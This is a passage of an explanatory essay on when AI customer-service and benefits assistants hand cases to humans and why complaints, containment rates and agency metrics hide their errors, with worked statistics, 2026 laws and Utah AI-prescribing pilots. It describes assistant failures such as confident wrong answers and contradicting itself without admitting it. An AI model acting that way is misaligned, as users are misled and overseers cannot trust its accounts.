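Wu and colleagues show more clearly what good records can do. They replayed conversations and traced each failure to a step in the process. In one set of 309 queries, the search step included the right help article in its top 50 results 97% of the time, but the ranking step put it first only 56% of the time. Replacing the language model changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than a percentage point. Without the trace, the team might have paid for a larger model and fixed very little. Reviewers later judged 89.5% of sessions correct under the new system, compared with 79.0% under the old one. These tests mostly measure whether the system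 chose the right article, and Wu and colleagues don't claim to have fully evaluated its decisions to hand over.

### Choosing cases by who would do better

The cost rule for escalation depends on how often the model is right and treats staff as equally reliable on every case. Research on "learning to defer" drops that assumption. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train such systems in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). For a given case, let p be the chance that the model is right and h the chance that the human is. With c_w as the cost of a wrong answer and c_e as the cost of an escalation, escalating is worthwhile when

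h − p > c_e / c_w.

If an error is as bad as 20 escalations, staff have to be more than five percentage points more accurate than the assistant. Some invented figures show how this differs from a confidence threshold:

| Kind of case | Assistant right | Staff right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed wording in the rules | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| Older person over the gross limit | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
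| Message in a second language | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| Office opening hours | 99% | 99% | 0 points |

A threshold of 60% would send staff only the cases with disputed wording, where they do barely better than the assistant, while learning to defer would send them the cases from older people and second-language speakers. When staff are equally accurate on all cases, both approaches send them the same ones.

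However, the rule requires an estimate of h. Mozannar and Sontag's method trains on cases with both a known correct answer and a human's answer. An operator is least likely to have such records for unusual users. If the operator knows only the average accuracy of its staff, the rule may send an obscure case to an adviser who is no more likely than the model to get it right.

Which member of staff gets the case also matters. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method for choosing among three simulated experts. The researchers built these from stored human labels for small photographs, adding errors so that each expert was good at different categories. The method consulted noticeably more accurate experts than a baseline that picked one at random whenever the model's confidence fell below 50%. This supports sending a disability question to a disability specialist,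 but the test didn't account for fatigue or backlogs, so a trial with working advisers could turn out differently.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting closer to a public assistant, in which a language model answers questions and the system learns during use which ones to pass to a limited number of experts. The system receives human feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after a delay. If the assistant never escalates people who live alone with an income over the limit, it gets no feedback showing that some of them qualify, and could easily continue never escalating them. Escalating a few randomly chosen cases where it is confident would break this cycle.

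### What a shortage of staff does to the rule

Suppose staff can take 200 cases a day, and the assistant receives 100 of the older people in the table and 300 of the second-language speakers. All 400 would gain more than five points from a human. Staff can take all the older people but only 100 of the second-language speakers. Each further escalation would displace a case that would gain 20 points, so the minimum worthwhile gain rises from 5 points to 20. The remaining 200 second-language speakers get an answer from the assistant that is too risky under the operator's own rule.

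The right minimum also changes from hour to hour, which is why *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the cost of deferring as something that varies with the state of the queue. In the simplest model of a queue, with one adviser and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is

wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ is the number the adviser can finish per hour. For an adviser who needs ten minutes per case on average, μ is 6:

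| Cases per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes |
| 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90 minutes |

A 20% increase in cases, from 4.5 to 5.4 an hour, triples the wait. Few people would wait that long. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately, but only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. If an operator escalates more readily without hiring anyone, some users who would have received a wrong answer may therefore hang up before they reach a person.

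The adviser could instead work faster. Cutting the average case from ten minutes to eight would reduce the 90-minute wait to 21 minutes, but the adviser might then not ask about the woman's age. CalChamber (2026), leading a coalition of businesses against California's new customer-service law, argued that time limits would rush staff into errors. The coalition had an interest in avoiding the law, but its argument is plausible.

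### Whether staff stay good at rare cases

Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of handing control back to people in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the rest, which tend to be harder. The operators then get less practice, and their skills fade. They also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, often without having followed what led up to it.

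Advice work might not follow this pattern, because rare escalation doesn't necessarily mean each adviser sees few unusual people. Suppose an office with 101 advisers receives 101,000 cases a month, 2,200 of them from atypical users. Without an assistant, each adviser sees about 22 atypical cases a month. The office then introduces an assistant that escalates 1,000 cases a month, 200 of them atypical. A single specialist who handled all 1,000 would see 200 atypical cases a month, about nine times as many as each adviser saw before. If 20 people shared the escalated cases alongside other duties, each would see about ten atypical ones. If the assistant was overconfident and escalated only ten atypical cases, most of the 20 would see none that month.

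So a small team that does this work full-time could become more skilled than the old staff, provided the trigger works. The team would still lack experience with cases that the assistant answers confidently but wrongly, because the assistant never escalates them.

A separate difficulty is that staff who check an assistant's drafts may start to overlook the wrong ones if nearly every draft is right. The classic evidence comes from a study of visual search, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

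Fleck and Mitroff replied in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people were just pressing "no" too quickly. When they let volunteers correct their last response, the effect disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues ran further experiments, published the same year, and concluded that the effect was robust. People saw as well as before but demanded more evidence before reporting a target. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped them keep a better standard for reporting targets afterwards.

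The effect also appeared in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Newer evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop.

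All of this evidence concerns images, and judging a benefit claim is slower and more deliberate, so it would be a mistake to apply the same percentages. But the mammography study suggests a simple precaution that an advice service could adopt. Managers can mix drafts with known errors into the normal queue, see how many the reviewers catch, and tell them the result.

### A legal right to a person

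From 1 January 2027, a California law will give customers of private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue a right to human help. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 1609, on 28 September 2026. When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule contact within one business day. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

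According to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026), the right applies during business hours, and calling the customer back within one business hour also satisfies it. Requests by email, web form or voicemail don't count. Customers can't sue, so enforcement depends on public prosecutors.

The law doesn't cover many of the people in this account. It applies only to private businesses, which leaves out tax authorities and benefits offices, and it exempts hospitals' communications about care. Yet *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, identifies legal rights, debts and healthcare as matters where being stuck with a chatbot is especially harmful.

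New York City has proposed a broader rule that covers phone menus as well as AI. Companies would have to give customers the option of dealing with a person and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 from the third violation. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November 2026.

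According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's blog post on the draft, *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a single step such as pressing 0 would have to put the customer in line for a person. If nobody was free or the line was unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative such as a contact form or a callback. At least once a year, companies would also have to count how many conversations ended without a transfer and how many involved someone who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would reveal some failures that the first misses, but the required logs would not show whether the person who took over solved the problem.

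Such rights should help people who know they are stuck or who would choose a human anyway. They also make it harder for companies to neglect escalation. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes escalation cheaper for Zendesk's customers, but Zendesk now earns more when fewer conversations reach a human.

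A right to a human that applies only on request doesn't help someone who believes a wrong answer, and it could leave them worse off. If 150 of an office's 200 daily slots go to people who ask for a person, only 50 remain for cases flagged by low model confidence or by a rule. A legal deadline for handling requests gives the office a reason to serve the people who ask first. New York's ban on repeated incorrect information doesn't depend on a request, so in principle it covers people who never complain, but the city would need another way to discover the errors.

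A duty to protect these users would have to depend on the case. For example, a regulator could require an assistant to check every fact that might reverse the result before telling someone they don't qualify, and to offer to connect them to a person if a fact is still missing. The 62-year-old woman would then hear about the exception without having to suspect that one existed.

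## What complaints, ratings and resolution figures miss

An operator usually learns that an answer was wrong from a user complaint or a staff review. Only a small, unrepresentative share of cases gets either, so the errors the operator knows about can be very different from those the assistant makes.

### Equal complaints, unequal errors

The assistant in the first section answers 100,000 cases a month and is wrong for 3% of typical users and 30% of atypical ones. Suppose typical users report 20% of the errors that affect them and atypical users report 2%, perhaps because fewer of them realise the answer was wrong or know where to complain.

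| | Typical users | Atypical users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers | 2,940 | 600 |
| Complaints | 588 | 12 |
| Complaints per 1,000 answers | 6 | 6 |

The two groups complain at the same rate, although one has ten times the error rate of the other. If every complaint is justified,

complaint rate = error rate × reporting rate.

The operator knows only the complaint rate, and a low one can mean few errors or few reports.

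Complaint totals are also a poor way to detect rising errors among atypical users. If the error rate for these users rose from 30% to 50%, they would send 20 complaints a month instead of 12, and the total would go from 600 to 608. That increase would be hard to notice because the total normally varies by about 25 from month to month by chance. Atypical users suffer 17% of the errors but send 2% of the complaints, so developers who fix whatever people complain about will spend nearly all their time on other users' problems.

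### Labels that exist for only some cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and used bail as one example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the records have no outcomes for defendants kept in jail. A program that predicts who will return may look accurate on released defendants but be wrong about the rest. Researchers can fill some of the gaps because some judges release more people than others. They can't do this with an assistant's records when users themselves decide whether a label exists.

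*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap at a company that made small loans. When a computer model was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed which of them was right. When the model would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan to record. Without further assumptions, the default rate in those cases could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Similarly, 600 valid complaints about 100,000 answers prove that the error rate is at least 0.6%, but they set no upper limit.

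In medicine, the problem is called verification bias. Studies of a stool test for bowel cancer often give a colonoscopy only to people who test positive, so they never find many of the cancers that the test missed. *Verification bias*, from Catalog of Bias, cites a pooled analysis in which the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 70% in studies with this bias and 36% in studies without it.

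An assistant's escalation trigger is a kind of test too, meant to detect cases the assistant would get wrong. Suppose staff review all 1,000 escalated cases in the example and find that the assistant would have been wrong in 500, of which 100 came from atypical users. The operator wants to know what share of all errors the trigger catches, but knows about only those missed errors that users reported.

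| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Missed errors reported | True share caught | Share the operator calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 400 | 2,940 | 588 | 12% | 40% |
| Atypical users | 100 | 600 | 12 | 14% | 89% |
| All users | 500 | 3,540 | 600 | 12% | 45% |

The trigger seems to protect atypical users especially well because so few of its failures for them come to light.

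Statisticians can correct for verification bias if someone also checks a sample of the cases that the test passed. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows that the standard corrections don't work well when there are few missed cases. If 3% of answers to typical users are wrong and staff check 50 at random, there is a 22% chance that they find no errors (0.97⁵⁰). The corrected figure would then show the trigger catching every error.

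### Who reports a problem

The reporting rates above are invented, but real ones do vary. Many North American cities have a phone line and app, usually known as 311, through which residents report problems such as fallen trees. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measured how quickly people in New York and Chicago use them. Nobody records when a tree falls, so the researchers relied on duplicates. The first report shows that a problem exists, and later reports of the same problem show how readily people nearby report it:

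reporting rate = later reports ÷ days from the first report to the city's response.

If ten fallen trees are reported 40 more times after the first reports, over a combined 200 days, the rate is 0.2 reports per tree per day, which implies that a fallen tree goes unreported for five days on average. For similar problems, some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and more college graduates.

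In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) trained a model to predict which New York apartment buildings would break the heating rules, based on features such as age and boiler type. They then compared its predictions with complaints about heating and hot water. In 19,317 buildings, or 13.8% of the total, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. These buildings were in areas with lower incomes and more people who spoke limited English than the places where people complained more than expected. The model was right only about 75% of the time, so some of the "missing" complaints must be the model's errors. People in areas with more residents over 70 also tended to complain more than expected, so not every vulnerable group was quieter.

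Wrong advice is harder to notice than a fallen tree or a cold radiator, so the gap in reporting it could be wider. But if the atypical users in the example reported errors a third as often as typical users, rather than a tenth, they would still complain more than three times as often per answer. Complaints would then understate how much more often the assistant fails atypical users, but would still show that it fails them more often.

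An operator could adapt the idea of counting duplicates to estimate how often users report an error. Once a complaint exposes a wrong answer, staff could find everyone else who received the same answer in the same circumstances and count how many of them complained. If 10 out of 500 did, the reporting rate for that error is 2%. This would be difficult if the assistant words every reply differently or has no record of its users' circumstances, and it can't reveal an error that nobody has reported.

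### How often users react to a failure

A user who doesn't complain may still correct the assistant or express annoyance during the conversation. For their March 2026 paper, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof measured how often this happens in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the conversations and found some kind of failure in 63% of them.

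| Failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible (the user didn't react) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible (the user reacted) | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed (the user reacted to some problems but missed others) | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation could belong to several. The first three in the table were by far the most common.

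| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The conversation stops without solving the problem |
| Silent mismatch | The reply is plausible but answers a different question |
| Confidence trap | The user accepts a wrong answer that sounds certain |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted |
| Death spiral | The assistant repeats itself despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant contradicts itself without admitting it |
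| Partial recovery | The assistant or user fixes part of an error |
| Mystery failure | None of the other types fits |

The flat "no" to the 62-year-old woman who asked about food assistance would be a confidence trap.

The classification had two stages. First, three models tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as "user corrects AI" or "factual error". Then Claude Opus 4.6 used a short summary of the tags, without the conversation itself, to classify whether there was a failure and of what kind. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it produced the highest agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table gives their agreement on 10,000 conversations. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

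| What the models read | Kappa | Published agreement | Same verdict on a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.62 | 86% | 72% |
| The conversation and the tags | 0.77 | 91% | 82% |
| The tags only | 0.84 | 94% | 88% |

The published agreement treats each of the four possible verdicts (no failure, visible, invisible and mixed) as a separate yes-or-no question, so two models that reach different verdicts still agree on the two that neither chose. This makes the published agreement higher than the last column, which is calculated from the published figures.

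High agreement is weaker evidence here than it looks. The models agreed more when they could not see the conversation, and since both read the same summary, a mistake in the tags would affect both verdicts. The tags were less consistent than the verdicts, with a kappa of only 0.49 on whether a conversation contained a factual error. These figures also compare models only with each other, so they don't measure whether a qualified person would have reached the same verdict.

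The 79% figure depends heavily on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent just one message, and someone who leaves after one reply can't object to it in the chat. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The study also defines failure broadly, so a story that isn't quite what the user wanted counts as much as a wrong fact about medicine. The study supports the claim that many failures draw no reaction, but 79% is a poor estimate for a service that gives advice.

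Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail in the same way by having two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) answer 2,000 of the single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original models to under 10% with the newer ones. The vast majority of the newer models' failures were still invisible, but the method almost guaranteed this because the people who wrote the messages never saw the new replies and so could not react to them. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although Claude Opus 4.6 judged some of its own answers.

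The tags from this second experiment also suggest that missing facts remain a problem. The models tagged 21.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies as answering without asking for necessary clarification, compared with 39.5% of the original replies. The models often differed on when to apply this tag, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The study doesn't show whether atypical users react less often than others, since it covers only English conversations and doesn't group users by circumstances or background. One clue is that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see that it doesn't work. A person who asks about an unfamiliar benefit rule can't test the answer that way.

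Even people who set out to collect silent failures will miss some. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) lists 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu ran. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, while most of the automated checks kept passing. The list could not include failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

### What "resolved" meant in tax chats

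Agencies often rely on their own records of whether staff or software dealt with a request. In its June 2026 audit of the IRS collection department, TIGTA examined such records for live chats, in which taxpayers exchange messages with staff after going through the chatbot. When a chat ends, the member of staff picks one of three codes:

- "Resolved or deflected" means that staff answered the question or referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.
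- "Disconnected" means that one side left or lost the connection.
- "Referred to ACS" means that staff could not help and told the taxpayer to phone the collection department.

The first code covers both people who got an answer and people who had to ask someone else. None of the codes records whether an answer was right.

The IRS also left out abandoned chats, which end before the taxpayer reaches anyone. TIGTA put them back in for 2023 and 2024:

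| Outcome | Chats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% |
| Abandoned | 136,838 | 22% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% |
| Referred to ACS | 81,377 | 13% |

Fifty-four percent of the chats went unresolved. Excluding abandoned chats would have raised the resolved share from 46% to 58%. It would also have hidden that abandoned chats tripled between the two years, from 33,781 (with January 2023 missing) to 103,057.

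All these figures are approximate because the records were unreliable. Staff sometimes chose several codes for a chat and sometimes none, and the total number of codes exceeded the number of chats by 22,628. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed three. The IRS could not explain why chats went unresolved because nobody had recorded the reasons.

The 54% doesn't measure the quality of the chatbot's own answers, which TIGTA tested separately in March 2025. The auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found that 29 of them (14%) had responses that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a form without instructions. The failure rate for the typed keywords described earlier was 83%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the chatbot served people whose problem was on the menu far better than people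 who had to describe it themselves. The IRS said it had since corrected the links and the insufficient responses. The auditors found these faults by trying the chatbot, which the IRS could have done at any time.

### Accurate figures for Social Security's phone line

Better record-keeping would not solve the whole problem. In *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined the national phone line of the agency that pays US retirement and disability benefits. The office concluded that the agency's published figures were accurate and that service improved during the year to September 2025.

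The line received about 94 million calls that year. Automation handled 35 million and staff handled 33 million. About 25 million ended without service because callers gave up waiting, didn't pick up when the agency called back, never got their callback or found all the lines busy.

The agency adds the first two numbers and reports 68 million callers "served". For automated calls, "served" means little more than that the caller used the system and didn't go on to speak to staff. The agency counts callers as abandoning the system only if they hang up before giving a response or completing a task, so someone who hangs up after hearing an irrelevant answer can count as served.

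The agency's phone bot sometimes gives irrelevant answers. It answers 74 frequently asked questions, which leaves out many unusual ones. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes a caller who asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The bot responded with information about a railroad retirement programme. The lawyer who recounted this said that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch but still cut off some callers when it classed their questions as answered. In about 25 test calls, AARP found that the bot sometimes confused retirement benefits with a separate benefit for people on low incomes. Neither these anecdotes nor the agency's figures can show how often the bot is wrong.

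The published measure of waiting, called average speed of answer, also leaves out a lot. It treats anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. The inspector general's report and Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* give enough detail to show the effect:

| How callers reached staff | Callers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
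| Stayed on hold | 9.3 million | 59 minutes |
| Received a callback | 23.8 million | 109 minutes |

If the callbacks count as zero, the average is

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 = 17 minutes,

which is close to the 15 minutes that the inspector general reported for the year. If they count in full, the average is

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) ÷ 33.1 = 95 minutes.

Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than staying on hold, so 95 minutes may overstate the burden. But neither average includes the callers who gave up or got a busy signal.

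Service improved by all of these measures. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average wait on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. But the Social Security Administration's press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, called the average speed of answer the "average wait time", which most readers would take to include callbacks. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had earlier told lawmakers that he oversaw a redesign of the agency's statistics page to emphasise automated calls over waiting times. He called the waiting times "discouraging" and suggested that they might put people off calling.

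The agency also surveys callers, but only those who spoke to a member of staff. Of the respondents, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation can leave feedback through the agency's website, so the group most at risk of silent failure has to make an extra effort to report one.

### What a containment rate counts

Companies that run assistants often report a containment rate:

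containment rate = contacts that end without reaching a human ÷ all contacts.

The containment rate is appealing because each contained contact saves staff time, but it counts a user who got the right answer, a user who believed a wrong one and a user who gave up as equal successes. On the Social Security phone line, staff handled 33 million of 94 million calls, so the containment rate, taken literally, would be 65%. About two in five of those contained calls ended without service, and the agency reports them separately.

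An operator can raise its containment rate by making the service worse. The assistant in the running example contains 100,000 of 101,000 cases, or 99.0%, including all 3,540 wrong answers. If the operator made staff so hard to reach that half of the 1,000 escalated users gave up, containment would rise to 99.5%. Atypical users would probably lose most, since their cases are more likely to need a person.

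### Signals that arrive later

What happens after a conversation usually reveals more than how it ended. Three kinds of evidence are worth collecting, although each represents some users better than others.

The cheapest measure is repeat contact. If someone asks about the same problem again within a few days, the first answer probably didn't work. New York's draft rule, described earlier, would have companies count people who return within 72 hours. To count them properly, an operator has to recognise the same person across chat, phone and office visits, which is difficult when users are anonymous. It also has to distinguish repeated problems from new ones. The measure misses anyone who believed a wrong answer, gave up or asked a charity instead. If atypical users are less likely to try again, repeat contacts will understate the assistant's errors with them, just as complaints do.

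Later reversals give firmer evidence, because an official has looked at the facts. An agency may refuse a claim that its assistant had encouraged, or an appeal may overturn a decision. But reversals reveal far more of the assistant's wrong "yes" answers than its wrong "no" answers, because people told they don't qualify are less likely to apply. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells 100 people that they qualify for a benefit and wrongly tells another 100 that they don't. If 60 of the first group apply and are refused, while only 5 of the second group apply anyway and succeed, the records will show 60 cases where the assistant was too generous and 5 where it was too strict. An operator that adjusted the assistant on this evidence would make it stricter, and it would wrongly tell more eligible people that they don't qualify.

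Follow-up surveys can reach people who would never complain or appeal, but those who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose an assistant helps 700 of 1,000 users, and 10% of the users it helped reply to a survey, compared with 5% of those it failed. The operator gets 70 good reports and 15 bad ones, which suggests a success rate of 82% when the true rate is 70%. If angry users are more likely to reply, the survey could instead underestimate the success rate. A survey only in English, or only online, will miss some of the people whom the assistant is most likely to fail.

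A survey's questions matter as much as its response rate. A month after her conversation, the 62-year-old woman might truthfully say that the assistant was clear and resolved her question. If the survey asked for her age, income and housing costs, and whether she had applied, staff could work out that she had missed a benefit she was entitled to. Checking answers this thoroughly costs money, so an operator could do it for only a sample of users and would have to choose them at random rather than wait for volunteers.

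## Measuring the error rate by auditing answered cases

Staff can estimate how often an assistant is wrong by checking a random sample of the cases it answered. Checking only escalations and complaints would miss most of its errors. Random selection gives every answer the same chance of being checked, whether or not anyone doubted it.

The sample should include people whom the assistant turned down, since wrong refusals are unlikely to surface later. For example, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions, with separate figures for accepted and denied requests.

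Reading the conversation may not be enough. A reviewer couldn't tell from the 62-year-old woman's message about food assistance that the flat "no" was wrong, so staff would have to contact her and ask her age. They won't reach everyone, which leaves uncertainty that a larger sample can't remove. Suppose they try to contact 250 users, reach 150 and find that 45 of them got a wrong answer. The error rate is 30% among those they reached, but among all 250 it could be from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the other 100 also got a wrong answer.

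### Sampling atypical users on purpose

In the running example, a random sample of 500 answers would contain about 10 answers to atypical users, of which about 3 would be wrong. Wrong answers to atypical users make up 0.6% of all answers, so the sample has a 5% chance of containing none (0.994⁵⁰⁰).

Staff can get a much better estimate by dividing the answers into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p, based on n cases, is roughly

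margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table compares two ways of choosing 500 cases.

| | Random sample | 250 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical cases reviewed | About 10 | 250 |
| Margin for the atypical rate | ±28 points | ±6 points |
| Margin for the typical rate | ±1.5 points | ±2.1 points |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and the margin of error is about twice as large. Auditing equal numbers of typical and atypical users' cases makes the estimate of the overall error rate slightly less precise, but makes the estimate for atypical users nearly five times as precise.

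Staff can't simply pool the two samples, because atypical users make up half of the reviewed cases but only 2% of the real ones. If the audit finds 8 errors among the 250 typical cases and 75 among the 250 atypical ones, the pooled rate is 16.6%. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of all answers, as in the first section:

0.98 × 3.2% + 0.02 × 30% = 3.7%.

A standard rule, associated with the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall rate for a fixed number of reviews. It makes each group's sample proportional to

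group's share × √(p(1 − p)),

so larger groups and groups with less predictable outcomes get more reviews. In the example, the rule assigns only 26 of the 500 reviews to atypical users, which leaves a margin of about ±18 points on their error rate. An operator that cares about each group should first decide how precise each estimate needs to be. The required sample is

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / margin².

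A margin of five points requires about 320 atypical cases and 45 typical ones. The operator can then use Neyman's rule to distribute the remaining reviews. Since it doesn't know p, it can start with a guess and revise it later, or assume 50%, which gives the largest sample it could need.

All of this assumes that the operator can recognise atypical users before choosing the sample, for instance from the language of a message. Finding groups that nobody thought to list is a separate problem. Even imperfect recognition helps. Suppose a filter marks 3,000 of the answers as probably going to atypical users, and is right about half of them. A sample of 250 marked cases would contain about 125 atypical users, compared with about 5 in a random sample of 250 from all the answers. But the filter would miss another 500 atypical users, who may be the most unusual, so staff should sample the unmarked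 cases too.

### What a clean audit proves

Even if an audit finds no errors, the true error rate may be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

This is called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works well for large samples but overstates the limit for small ones.

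| Cases without an error | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

If the audit finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two errors it is about 6.3/n.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. Adults upload photos of their face and give some health information to an app from Nolla Health, and the AI chooses from a list of approved creams and gels. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), oversight loosens in three stages:

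1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. The AI issues prescriptions by itself in a stage covering 500 patients, and a physician reviews them daily.
3. Physicians review a weekly sample.

Public accounts differ on the details. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients, so full review would end at roughly the 600th patient rather than the 500th. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter initial approval, by two independent physicians, and monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the final stage.

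Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 500 patients. The rule of three then puts the average error rate below 0.6%. But if 10 of those patients belong to an unusual subgroup, such as people with a rare condition that looks like acne, the limit for that subgroup is 26%. With 600 patients, 12 of them from the subgroup, the limits would be 0.5% and 22%.

For the pilot to advance, the office requires that physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and that the AI never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. If the AI prescribed the wrong cream to all ten people in the subgroup and was right about everyone else, agreement would still be 98%.

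Random sampling in the final stage would add evidence about the subgroup slowly. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians audited 10% of them, they would see about two patients from the subgroup each month. After a year without an error, the upper limit on the subgroup's error rate would still be about 12%.

The pilot's safeguards make this less worrying. It excludes minors, severe cases and people who are pregnant or have organ impairment, which should keep many unusual patients from getting an AI prescription. It also covers only low-risk topical drugs. A 12% limit might be acceptable for acne cream, though not for advice about insulin. Patients can also ask for a free physician consultation at any time.

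Another Utah pilot has moved towards sampling by group. Doctronic's AI could originally advance to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of AI Policy says each medication group now has to reach 250 on its own. Under the old rule, a group that made up 2% of prescriptions might have had only five reviews. Even if those reviews found no errors, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be 45%, compared with 1.2% after 250 reviews with no errors. A medication group can still contain a small minority of unusual patients. The office's status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, lists effects on specific patient populations among the outcomes it plans to collect later.

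Requiring a higher agreement rate doesn't solve this. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. A subgroup that makes up 2% of patients would account for about 20 of those 1,000 requests. The AI could get nine of those 20 wrong and still pass if it made no other errors.

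Regulators also have to be careful when they combine random reviews with reviews that a problem triggered. In the final stage of the acne pilot, physicians check every reported adverse event and disagreement as well as the random sample. Suppose there are 1,000 prescriptions. Physicians check all 20 with a reported problem and find 12 errors, then check a random 98 of the other 980 and find 2. Pooling them gives an error rate of 12%. But each randomly chosen case stands for ten prescriptions, so the better estimate is

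(12 + 2 × 10) / 1,000 = 3.2%.

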